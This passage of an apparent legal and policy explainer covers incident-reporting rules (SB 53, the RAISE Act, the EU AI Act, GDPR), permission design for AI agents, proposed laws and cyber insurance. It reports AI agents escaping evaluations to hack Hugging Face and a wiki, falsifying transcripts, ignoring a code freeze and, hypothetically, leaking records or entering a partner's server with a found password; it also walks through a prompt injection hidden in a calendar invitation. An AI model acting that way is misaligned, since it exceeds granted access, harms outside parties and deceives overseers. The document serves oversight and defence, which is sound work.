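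A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

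That last phrase avoids the difficulty that defeats a hacking prosecution. The state only has to compare what the model did with a human crime, without finding a person with a guilty mind or treating the model as a person. The model doesn't need to exceed its permissions either. An agent that sends blackmail from its own email account commits extortion in this sense, although threatening one executive would fall far short of the billion-dollar threshold.

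Deception is the only trigger that doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm. An agent could meet it without exceeding its permissions, for example by falsifying the logs its developer relies on. But the agent must deceive the developer. If the billing agent deceived the billing company, which didn't train the model, this part of the law wouldn't apply.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the Hugging Face break-in against this definition. The three triggers that require harm clearly weren't met. On deception, they thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their task, and public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide this. The exercise was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exclusion for tests probably didn't apply. They found the increase in catastrophic risk hardest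 to establish, because the harm was limited and far from mass injury.

California's officials reached the same conclusion. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the event "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before Wijk and colleagues published their finding that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. That finding makes the case for deception considerably stronger than it looked in July, but it is weaker evidence of a higher risk of catastrophe.

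Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a developer to report an event only if it has already concluded that the model was both deceptive and dangerous. Officials need the report to find out whether the model was either. A developer that investigates less thoroughly will also find fewer events that it has to report.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena describe the laws' definition of a critical safety incident as identical to California's. In *AI Goes Off Script*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) note that the two states shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. They add that no known breakout has clearly met the definition.

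The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had almost the same wording. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He is probably right, since nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and the bill didn't require deception. The wording also suits acts within an agent's permissions much better than the present definition, because it compares what the agent did with what someone asked it to do. But agents constantly take small steps that nobody requested, so whether an event had to be reported would depend almost entirely on how regulators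 judged the risk.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

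Providers of high-risk AI systems must report such incidents under Article 73, and developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report them under Article 55.

A provider might argue that an agent acting within its permissions had not malfunctioned. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 makes that difficult. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists "unexpected behaviors" among its examples of an incident or malfunction, along with misclassifications and downtime. The harm is a bigger obstacle. Data protection is a fundamental right, so a leak might seem to qualify, but A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that only infringements that significantly interfere with protected rights on a large scale are reportable. The billing agent's 300 emails would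 fall short even if the agent were a high-risk system. (The Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the main rules on high-risk systems, so providers should check which dates now apply.)

Article 55 has a similar problem with cyberattacks that injure nobody. Fischer and Presta point out that Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

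OpenAI did report that incident to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It is less clear whether OpenAI reported its other incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed receiving a report but wouldn't give its date. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, says OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. It also quotes the Commission confirming that it had no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that outside researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted in May. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit a flaw.

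The wiki shows that an event can lack a clear reporting deadline. The voluntary Code of Practice that OpenAI signed gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web argues that unintended behaviour with no demonstrable harm has no obvious deadline.

### Who must report and how quickly

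| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Does a within-permission act count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller of the data | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Yes, if it exposes, alters or destroys personal data and may put people at risk |
| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | Yes, if the effects are significant |
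| SEC rules | Listed companies | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Probably, if it is material |
| US critical infrastructure rule | Covered companies, once a final rule takes effect | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident occurred | Disputed, because of "without lawful authority" |
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited vulnerability | Manufacturers | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available | No, unless a malicious actor exploited a flaw |
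| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only with grave harm, or deception of the developer that shows a higher catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | As under SB 53 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Generally 15 days, but 10 for a death and two for critical infrastructure | Yes, if it leads to a listed harm |
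| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Yes, if it leads to a listed harm, but unreleased models are disputed |

### The Commission's questions and the research exemption

The AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and is using the summer's intrusions as its first test. OpenAI and Anthropic had each handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

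The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of December 4 cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wants to know whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU. Its spokesperson said publicly only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies".

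The companies' best defence is that the Act may not cover the tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a European think tank's analysis, applies this exclusion to OpenAI, whose evaluation was internal and whose main model was unreleased. It adds that the incident duties in Article 55 bind providers of models already on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

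The Commission could reply that Article 55 also requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, as well as from their sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a developer with a model on the European market must also address the risks of developing its next one.

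That reading gives the word "development" some effect, but it fits poorly with the exemption. Article 55 applies to models that meet the Act's definition, and an unreleased research model apparently doesn't. The Commission's case is easier for models that were already on sale when the tests took place, because the exemption covers testing before release. It doesn't obviously protect a later exercise with a commercial model, even one run with its safeguards off. The answer for Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents could therefore differ from model to model.

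Article 2(8) also removes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but this helps the Commission less than it might seem. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. Although the event involved Hugging Face's live systems, OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside the laboratory.

A research exemption is reasonable because a university shouldn't need a compliance department to try out an idea. That reasoning doesn't apply very well to a company running hundreds of agents on hacking tasks with the usual filters off. If the exemption covers such tests, the EU's reporting duty begins only after one of the riskier stages has ended.

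Whatever the answer, the companies can be fined if they refuse a request or give misleading answers, which Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, says is "finable on its own". Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Proposals for broader reporting

Fischer and Presta conclude that no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report a breakout. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act includes incident reporting, but it would bind companies only if Congress passes it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI seeking a tougher version of a California law it had opposed. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the governor told state agencies in September to draw up AI safety regulations.

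*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and rules on which data developers must preserve. With these changes, OpenAI might have had to report in May, when one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet, instead of after the damage at Hugging Face.

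This would produce many more reports, most of them routine. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at first, then a fuller account once the company has dealt with the problem, and periodic summaries for less urgent events. The extra reports seem worthwhile, since even a brief notice in May would have let someone outside OpenAI ask questions.

### Common mistakes

The most serious mistake is to close a case as a software fault because nobody found an intruder. Under the GDPR and NIS2, a software fault that exposes records or stops a service can be reportable even if there was no intruder. If the team sends the ticket back to the engineers, the 72-hour reporting deadline may pass before anyone considers whether to report. It is also a mistake to close a case because the agent had a valid login, since an agent can use permitted access to disclose data in a way the company never approved.

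Companies also make the mistake of starting with the AI laws. In variant A, the billing company's duty to report most likely comes from ordinary data protection law, which has no special rules for agents. The company could miss that duty if it read SB 53 and the AI Act, correctly decided that neither applies to it, and stopped there.

Most of these laws allow a report to be made before the cause is fully understood, which matters when the cause is a model's behaviour, because that may never be fully explained. A controller can send the GDPR details in stages, and a developer can amend a report under SB 53. OpenAI notified the Australian government late about the Medicare statistics portal and sent the notice to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.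 Reporting is also not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes of the Commission's template for Article 55.

A&O Shearman points out that the same event can trigger reporting duties under several EU laws, so one report may not be enough. The AI Act reduces some of the overlap, but the authorities differ, and notifying the AI Office does not notify a data protection authority.

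Finally, the company whose agent caused the harm may not be the one that must report it. In variant B, the partner controls the data on its server, so the partner has the GDPR duty if the agent saw personal data there. The partner's 72 hours start when it becomes aware of the breach, and it may hear of the breach only from the billing company, much as two of the organisations that Claude models entered heard from Anthropic. None of the rules in the table clearly requires an operator to warn a stranger whose system its agent has entered, but the billing company should warn the partner at once, because the partner can't change a stolen password or warn its customers until it knows about the intrusion.

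## Writing permissions so that a departure counts as unauthorized

Most of the definitions that could apply to the billing agent depend in some way on what its operator had approved. The operator can settle much of that in advance by making the agent's credentials, technical controls and written instructions set the same limit. An agent that exceeds that limit acts without authorization on both the control reading and the grantor reading. This makes an event easier to classify and report, but hacking laws still require a person with a guilty mind.

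Official guidance on this is still at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues at NIST proposed a project that would apply existing identity standards to agents and produce a practice guide with worked examples. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), and NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. The project covers agents inside an enterprise and for now leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it could help the billing company but not the partner whose server somebody else's agent enters.

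### A separate identity for each agent

The OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains widely used login standards, considers this the most important change. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes private equity firms whose AI assistants log in to email with partners' credentials, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then record everything the AI does as the human's actions.

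An agent with its own identity leaves its own audit trail, and the operator can shut it off without locking out an employee. Few organisations seem to have this in place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of respondents could trace agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems.

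Giving an agent its own login with broad access could make a departure harder to call unauthorized under the CFAA. On Orin Kerr's test, an agent using an employee's login is authorized only while it does the employee's work, but that limit doesn't apply when the agent has its own login. The operator should therefore narrow the agent's access when giving it a separate login.

The main difficulty is registering and maintaining all these identities. The OpenID Foundation reports that companies give their identity teams days rather than months to connect agents, and the teams fall back on API keys. In March 2026, most developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required such keys for direct access to their models.

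An agent's identity can also go out of date. An agent that could only read a calendar last month may have gained a payment tool since then. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying the credential to a digital fingerprint of the agent's model, instructions and tools, so that a change to any of them invalidates it. Adding the payment tool would then invalidate the credential, but so would correcting a typo in the instructions, which would interrupt the agent's work.

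### Credentials for one task and a short time

An ordinary permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or the task. Surapani and colleagues want each task to come with an *authorization envelope*, a record of the operations, objects and recipients it covers, how long it lasts, and how far the agent may delegate. In their example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and the envelope allows a payment of up to $1,500 for that trip. The $847 fare the agent finds is within the envelope, but a $1,600 fare or a flight to Osaka would fall outside it.

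Software outside the model has to check the envelope. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, not the decision itself. The model proposes a tool call, and a *policy enforcement point*, a checkpoint between the agent and the tool, allows or refuses it.

They trace how this works for a calendar assistant that a user has asked to summarise the week's meetings:

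1. The system issues an envelope that covers reading that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The assistant reads the calendar. One invitation contains a planted sentence asking for the user's salary information to go to an outside address.
3. The assistant tries to look up the salary. The checkpoint refuses, because the personnel system is outside the envelope and the request came from untrusted text.
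4. The assistant tries to send the email, and the checkpoint refuses that too.
5. The checkpoint logs the refusals, and the user can review them.

The checkpoint doesn't need to recognise the planted sentence as an attack. This matters even more for an agent that acts alone. If the assistant had decided on its own to look up the salary, there would be no untrusted text to detect, but the personnel system would still be outside the envelope.

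Time limits work similarly. The OpenID Foundation recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes, but its members have seen live systems with tokens that last four months. The foundation wants agents to have *zero standing privilege*, meaning no access between tasks. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, partly supports this by letting an agent start with narrow access and request more when an operation needs it.

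These checks slow an agent down. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a full check may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds each, 300 calls would add a minute to a task. A strict checkpoint will also refuse some legitimate work, and Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always leave out how often this happens. The omission matters because a system that refuses everything gets a perfect security score.

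If a model writes the permission envelope by translating the user's request into limits, the system under control helps set its own rules, and a planted instruction could widen those limits. Fixed templates are safer for common tasks, but they won't cover unusual ones.

The most serious gap is the lack of a mechanism that limits what an agent may learn by combining several permitted data sources. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found none. An agent that works out salaries from budget files and offer letters, as in Anthropic's example, would pass every check if its task covered each file.

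### A written purpose and forbidden acts

Written instructions take little effort to write and are the best evidence of what an operator approved. They should list the systems and records the agent may use, the acts it is forbidden to take, and the steps to follow when the task seems impossible. Some actions by AISI's agents were hard to call unauthorized because there was apparently no written limit on internet use.

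A ban on opening a named folder is more useful than an instruction to "use company data responsibly", because an agent or an auditor can tell whether an act breaks the ban. Under the CFAA, even a specific ban may need a technical control enforcing it for a violation to count as unauthorized.

Some proposals would build the purpose into the credential. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* describes a scheme that ties each authorization to a stated intent, with a chain of signatures leading back to a human pseudonym. The think tank reports near-perfect resistance to planted instructions on standard benchmarks. That is encouraging for preventing hijacking, but it doesn't show how the scheme would handle an agent that interprets a vague intent too broadly.

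A signature can prove that the holder of a key delegated a task. Surapani and colleagues point out that it can't prove the person intended a particular later step, because a model chose that step. For example, a manager's signature on "resolve billing tickets" doesn't show that the manager intended any action on 12,000 unrelated records.

Instructions also fail if the agent ignores them, as Replit's did during the freeze. They still help afterwards, because an investigator can use them to show that the agent broke a rule. But a written ban that no control enforces can count against the operator, as a risk memo can.

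### Approval and revocation

An operator can require a person's approval for acts that are hard to undo. Surapani and colleagues propose letting low-risk reading go ahead with a narrowly scoped token and a log entry, and having the server check medium-risk operations. A person would approve outside messages, payments, deletions, permission changes and software releases. That person should see the exact action, its recipient and the material that prompted it, and be able to accept, narrow or refuse the request.

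People stop reading approval requests that come too often. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to a phone until its owner taps "approve". Because an approval records the operator's agreement, a careless click can make an unwanted act legally authorized. The OpenID Foundation prefers that people set rules in advance about what an agent may do and when it must stop and ask, and that software enforce them. This seems right for routine work, with individual approval kept for the few acts that can't be decided by a rule.

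Revocation makes unauthorized access unusually easy for an investigator to identify, because nobody can plausibly claim that an agent was still authorized after the operator withdrew its access. Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user gives an agent permission to query a database for an hour, then cancels it after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail, even if the agent has kept a copy of its credential. The system also has to handle a query already running when the user cancels.

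Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause damage, for example if it has charged a customer but not yet recorded the payment. Revoking permission also works poorly between companies, since one company's cancellation may not reach an agent that another company runs.

### Terms of service for agents

A website's owners don't control the agents that visit it, so they have to state their conditions to strangers. Their terms could require agents to identify themselves, bar them from certain areas and limit how much they post. The owners of the German wiki would have had a stronger case if they had published such terms and required a login to edit.

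Terms support a contract claim better than a criminal charge, for the reasons that troubled the courts in *Van Buren* and Amazon's case. They are also hard to enforce because, as NIST notes, a business may struggle to distinguish an agent from a human customer, especially if the customer has shared a password. A site that needs to tell them apart should give agents a separate way in, with their own tokens, and refuse agent requests that lack one. The drawback is that the site loses customers whose agents can't use that route.

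The draft *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) would take some control over access away from platforms. It would guarantee agents secure access to certain large platforms and create a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents. In return, an agent would have to make clear to outside websites that it has valid authorization. This could spare websites some guesswork about which agents are authorized, but it would do little about unregistered agents.

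### The billing agent with new permissions

Suppose the billing agent in the constructed case normally handles 200 tickets a night, each about one customer. The company could replace its blanket access to customer records with permissions like these:

- The agent has its own account, which can read records but can't edit them, and can't create tickets.
- Each ticket comes with a token that opens one customer's record and expires after 15 minutes or when the ticket closes.
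- After 250 records in one night, the agent stops and an alert goes to the staff on call.
- The agent may email a customer's details only to the address on that customer's record. Any other recipient needs a manager's approval.
- The agent can connect only to the ticket system, the customer database and the mail server.
- The written instructions forbid opening any record without a ticket and using any credential the company didn't issue to the agent. If the agent concludes that somebody outside should be warned, it must tell a named compliance officer.

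| Act | Old permissions | New permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record that a ticket concerns | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reading 12,000 unrelated records | Allowed | Refused, because no ticket token opens them |
| Emailing 300 records to an outside body | Allowed | Refused unless a manager approves |
| Entering the partner's server with a found password | Not blocked | Refused, because the agent can't connect to it |
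| Sending a customer a wrong answer about a bill | Allowed | Still allowed |

On an ordinary night, the agent can now open at most 200 records, or 0.5% of the database, instead of the 30% it read in variant A. It can't redirect an email by changing a customer's address, because its access is read-only. An outsider could still file false tickets to make it open more records, but the nightly limit would stop it after 50 extra records.

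Under the new permissions, a refused request for an unrelated record is an attempt at unauthorized access, which is enough to count as an attack under NIST's definition for operational systems. If the agent got around the checkpoint and read the 12,000 records, that access would be unauthorized on either reading. The company might then have more to report under the GDPR, because it could no longer argue that the agent was allowed to read the 11,700 records it didn't send.

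The CFAA would still not make the company criminally liable for what its agent did in the company's own database. The new limits matter more if an employee deliberately uses the agent to get around the checkpoint that blocks access.

This arrangement is somewhat inconvenient, because a ticket about a couple with two accounts would need a second token. If one ticket in twenty were like that, staff would have ten requests to answer each night, which is tolerable if someone is available to do it.

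### Three ways to change the definitions

A company can fix its own permissions but not the definitions in laws and standards. Legislators and standards bodies have three main options.

Replacing "person" with "entity" is the shortest amendment. It fits the older security vocabulary, in which a program can be a system entity, and it would let insider programmes and threat models cover agents without new rules. But the word is ambiguous. Chubb's *ForeFront Portfolio 3.0 CyberSecurity Coverage Part* (2010), an insurance form, refers to "a natural person or an entity" that has accessed a system without authorization. In a commercial contract, "entity" most naturally means a company or similar body, so the phrase may not cover an AI agent. The change would achieve little in the CFAA, whose definition of "person" already includes "other entity". In an insider policy, it could also cover every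 backup script.

Creating a separate category for AI agents avoids these problems. A standard could require an operator to list its agents, rate what each can do and log its actions, without anyone having to decide whether they have intentions. The OpenID Foundation gives a reason for treating agents differently from other software: they choose their own actions, often based on untrusted material, yet some organisations regard them as "just automation" and apply few identity controls. Deciding what belongs in the category is difficult, because a loose definition might include an ordinary script that calls a model once. The vocabulary also changes quickly. NIST's project used the term "AI agents" at the start of the year and now uses "SI agents", for "Super Intelligence".

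The third option is to keep treating the agent as a system and holding its operator responsible for its failures. This fits the Ninth Circuit's view of Perplexity's Assistant as a tool, and it puts responsibility on somebody who can pay compensation and change the permissions. It also avoids having to establish the agent's intent. However, operators may treat every departure as a software fault and never plan for an agent that looks for ways around a control. This approach can also be unfair to an operator when the developer trained the behaviour that caused the harm.

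The second and third options work well together. Security standards need a category for agents, because defenders must plan for what an agent might do. Liability law mostly needs a company to hold responsible, and a new category would help there only if it didn't let that company shift the blame. Changing "person" to "entity" is the least useful of the three, except in narrow definitions that also specify whether software counts as an entity.

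Any of these amendments could be too broad if it made every departure from a stated purpose unauthorized. An agent takes many small steps that nobody listed. If each step had a 1% chance of falling outside a broadly worded purpose, a task of 300 steps would have about a 95% chance of at least one violation (assuming the steps are independent). The amendment would also cover people, such as an employee who asks the company's agent to improve a personal letter. Broad purpose limits are a reasonable basis for monitoring, discipline or contracts, but criminal law should require something narrower, such as getting past a technical barrier or opening data that a rule specifically put off limits.

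### The Stop Rogue AI Act

A House bill from September 2026 takes the second approach without changing the definition of a crime. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year after enactment to publish standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would cover checking what agents do, testing their reliability and keeping tamper-proof logs. Organisations would maintain a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents". *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, quotes his Republican co-sponsor, Mike Lawler, on the need to know what agents can access and "who is responsible for them".

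The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal civilian agencies would apply them with CISA's help, and the bill would push contractors bidding for new federal work to meet them. An inventory and good logs would help an investigator establish whose agent acted and with which credentials. The investigator still couldn't tell from them what the operator had approved unless the standards also required written limits, a requirement NIST could usefully add. The bill's supporters include security companies such as Palo Alto Networks, but Axios notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress.

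### How cyber insurance treats an agent

Insurers face the same problem of definition, and a policyholder may learn only after a loss whether it is covered. Many policies pay for a "security failure" or "unauthorized access". Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) points out that an agent with valid credentials may cause a loss without either. The law firm expects cyber insurance to pay more readily when an agent causes a recognised event, such as a data breach, than when it makes an expensive decision within its authority. The second kind of loss may belong under professional liability insurance instead.

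Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* reports that most cyber policies require an unauthorised human actor or malicious code that a human deployed, which could leave even a victim like Hugging Face without clear cover. Reed Smith's *Navigating Cyber Risk* also says that most policies refer to access by a person. Fenwick, another law firm, however, finds that cyber policies remain the most stable source of cover for AI risks.

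A general answer is unsafe because coverage depends on each policy's wording. Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus Policy*, a specimen dated January 2026, defines an employee as "any individual" whose labour the company engages and directs, so an AI agent can't be a rogue employee. The policy also insures "any agent", but only while acting at the company's direction and under its supervision. "Agent" here presumably has its legal meaning. Even if it covered software, the billing agent would not qualify once it disobeyed. This matters less than it seems, because the company is insured in its own right. The policy covers business interruption from an "operational system failure" as well as a malicious one, which may apply when an agent breaks something by mistake.

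Whether an insurance policy covers harm by rogue staff often depends on what senior people knew. Beazley's *First Party Cyber* (2021) excludes losses from the misuse of third parties' information if a member of the company's "control group" knew of or agreed to it. It also excludes such misuse "by, or on behalf of" the company, regardless of who knew. In variant B, an insurer with that wording could argue that the billing agent took the partner's information on the company's behalf. The company would reply that it had forbidden the agent to use stray passwords, and the rewritten instructions would be its best evidence.

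Insurers are moving towards clearer wording. Carrier Management (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policies, mostly to explain how existing cover applies to AI, though some in the industry are discussing exclusions. The insurer Coalition promotes its own product in *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026), saying that its definition of a security failure includes AI-specific events. It calls AI "a tool of the business" even when the AI acts on its own, which is a commercial version of the third option for amending definitions. Even explicit cover can be limited. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a $5 million programme that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

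Human oversight may affect insurance terms. *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company* (Garlick, 2026) quotes a lawyer, Philip James, who says insurers tend to cover supervised AI but hesitate over fully autonomous agents unless these have detailed instructions on what *not* to do. Before renewal, an operator should therefore ask its insurer whether the policy covers a loss caused by the operator's own agent using a valid login, with no outsider involved. It should have the answer written into the policy, and keep the logs of instructions, permissions and approvals that Morgan Lewis recommends.
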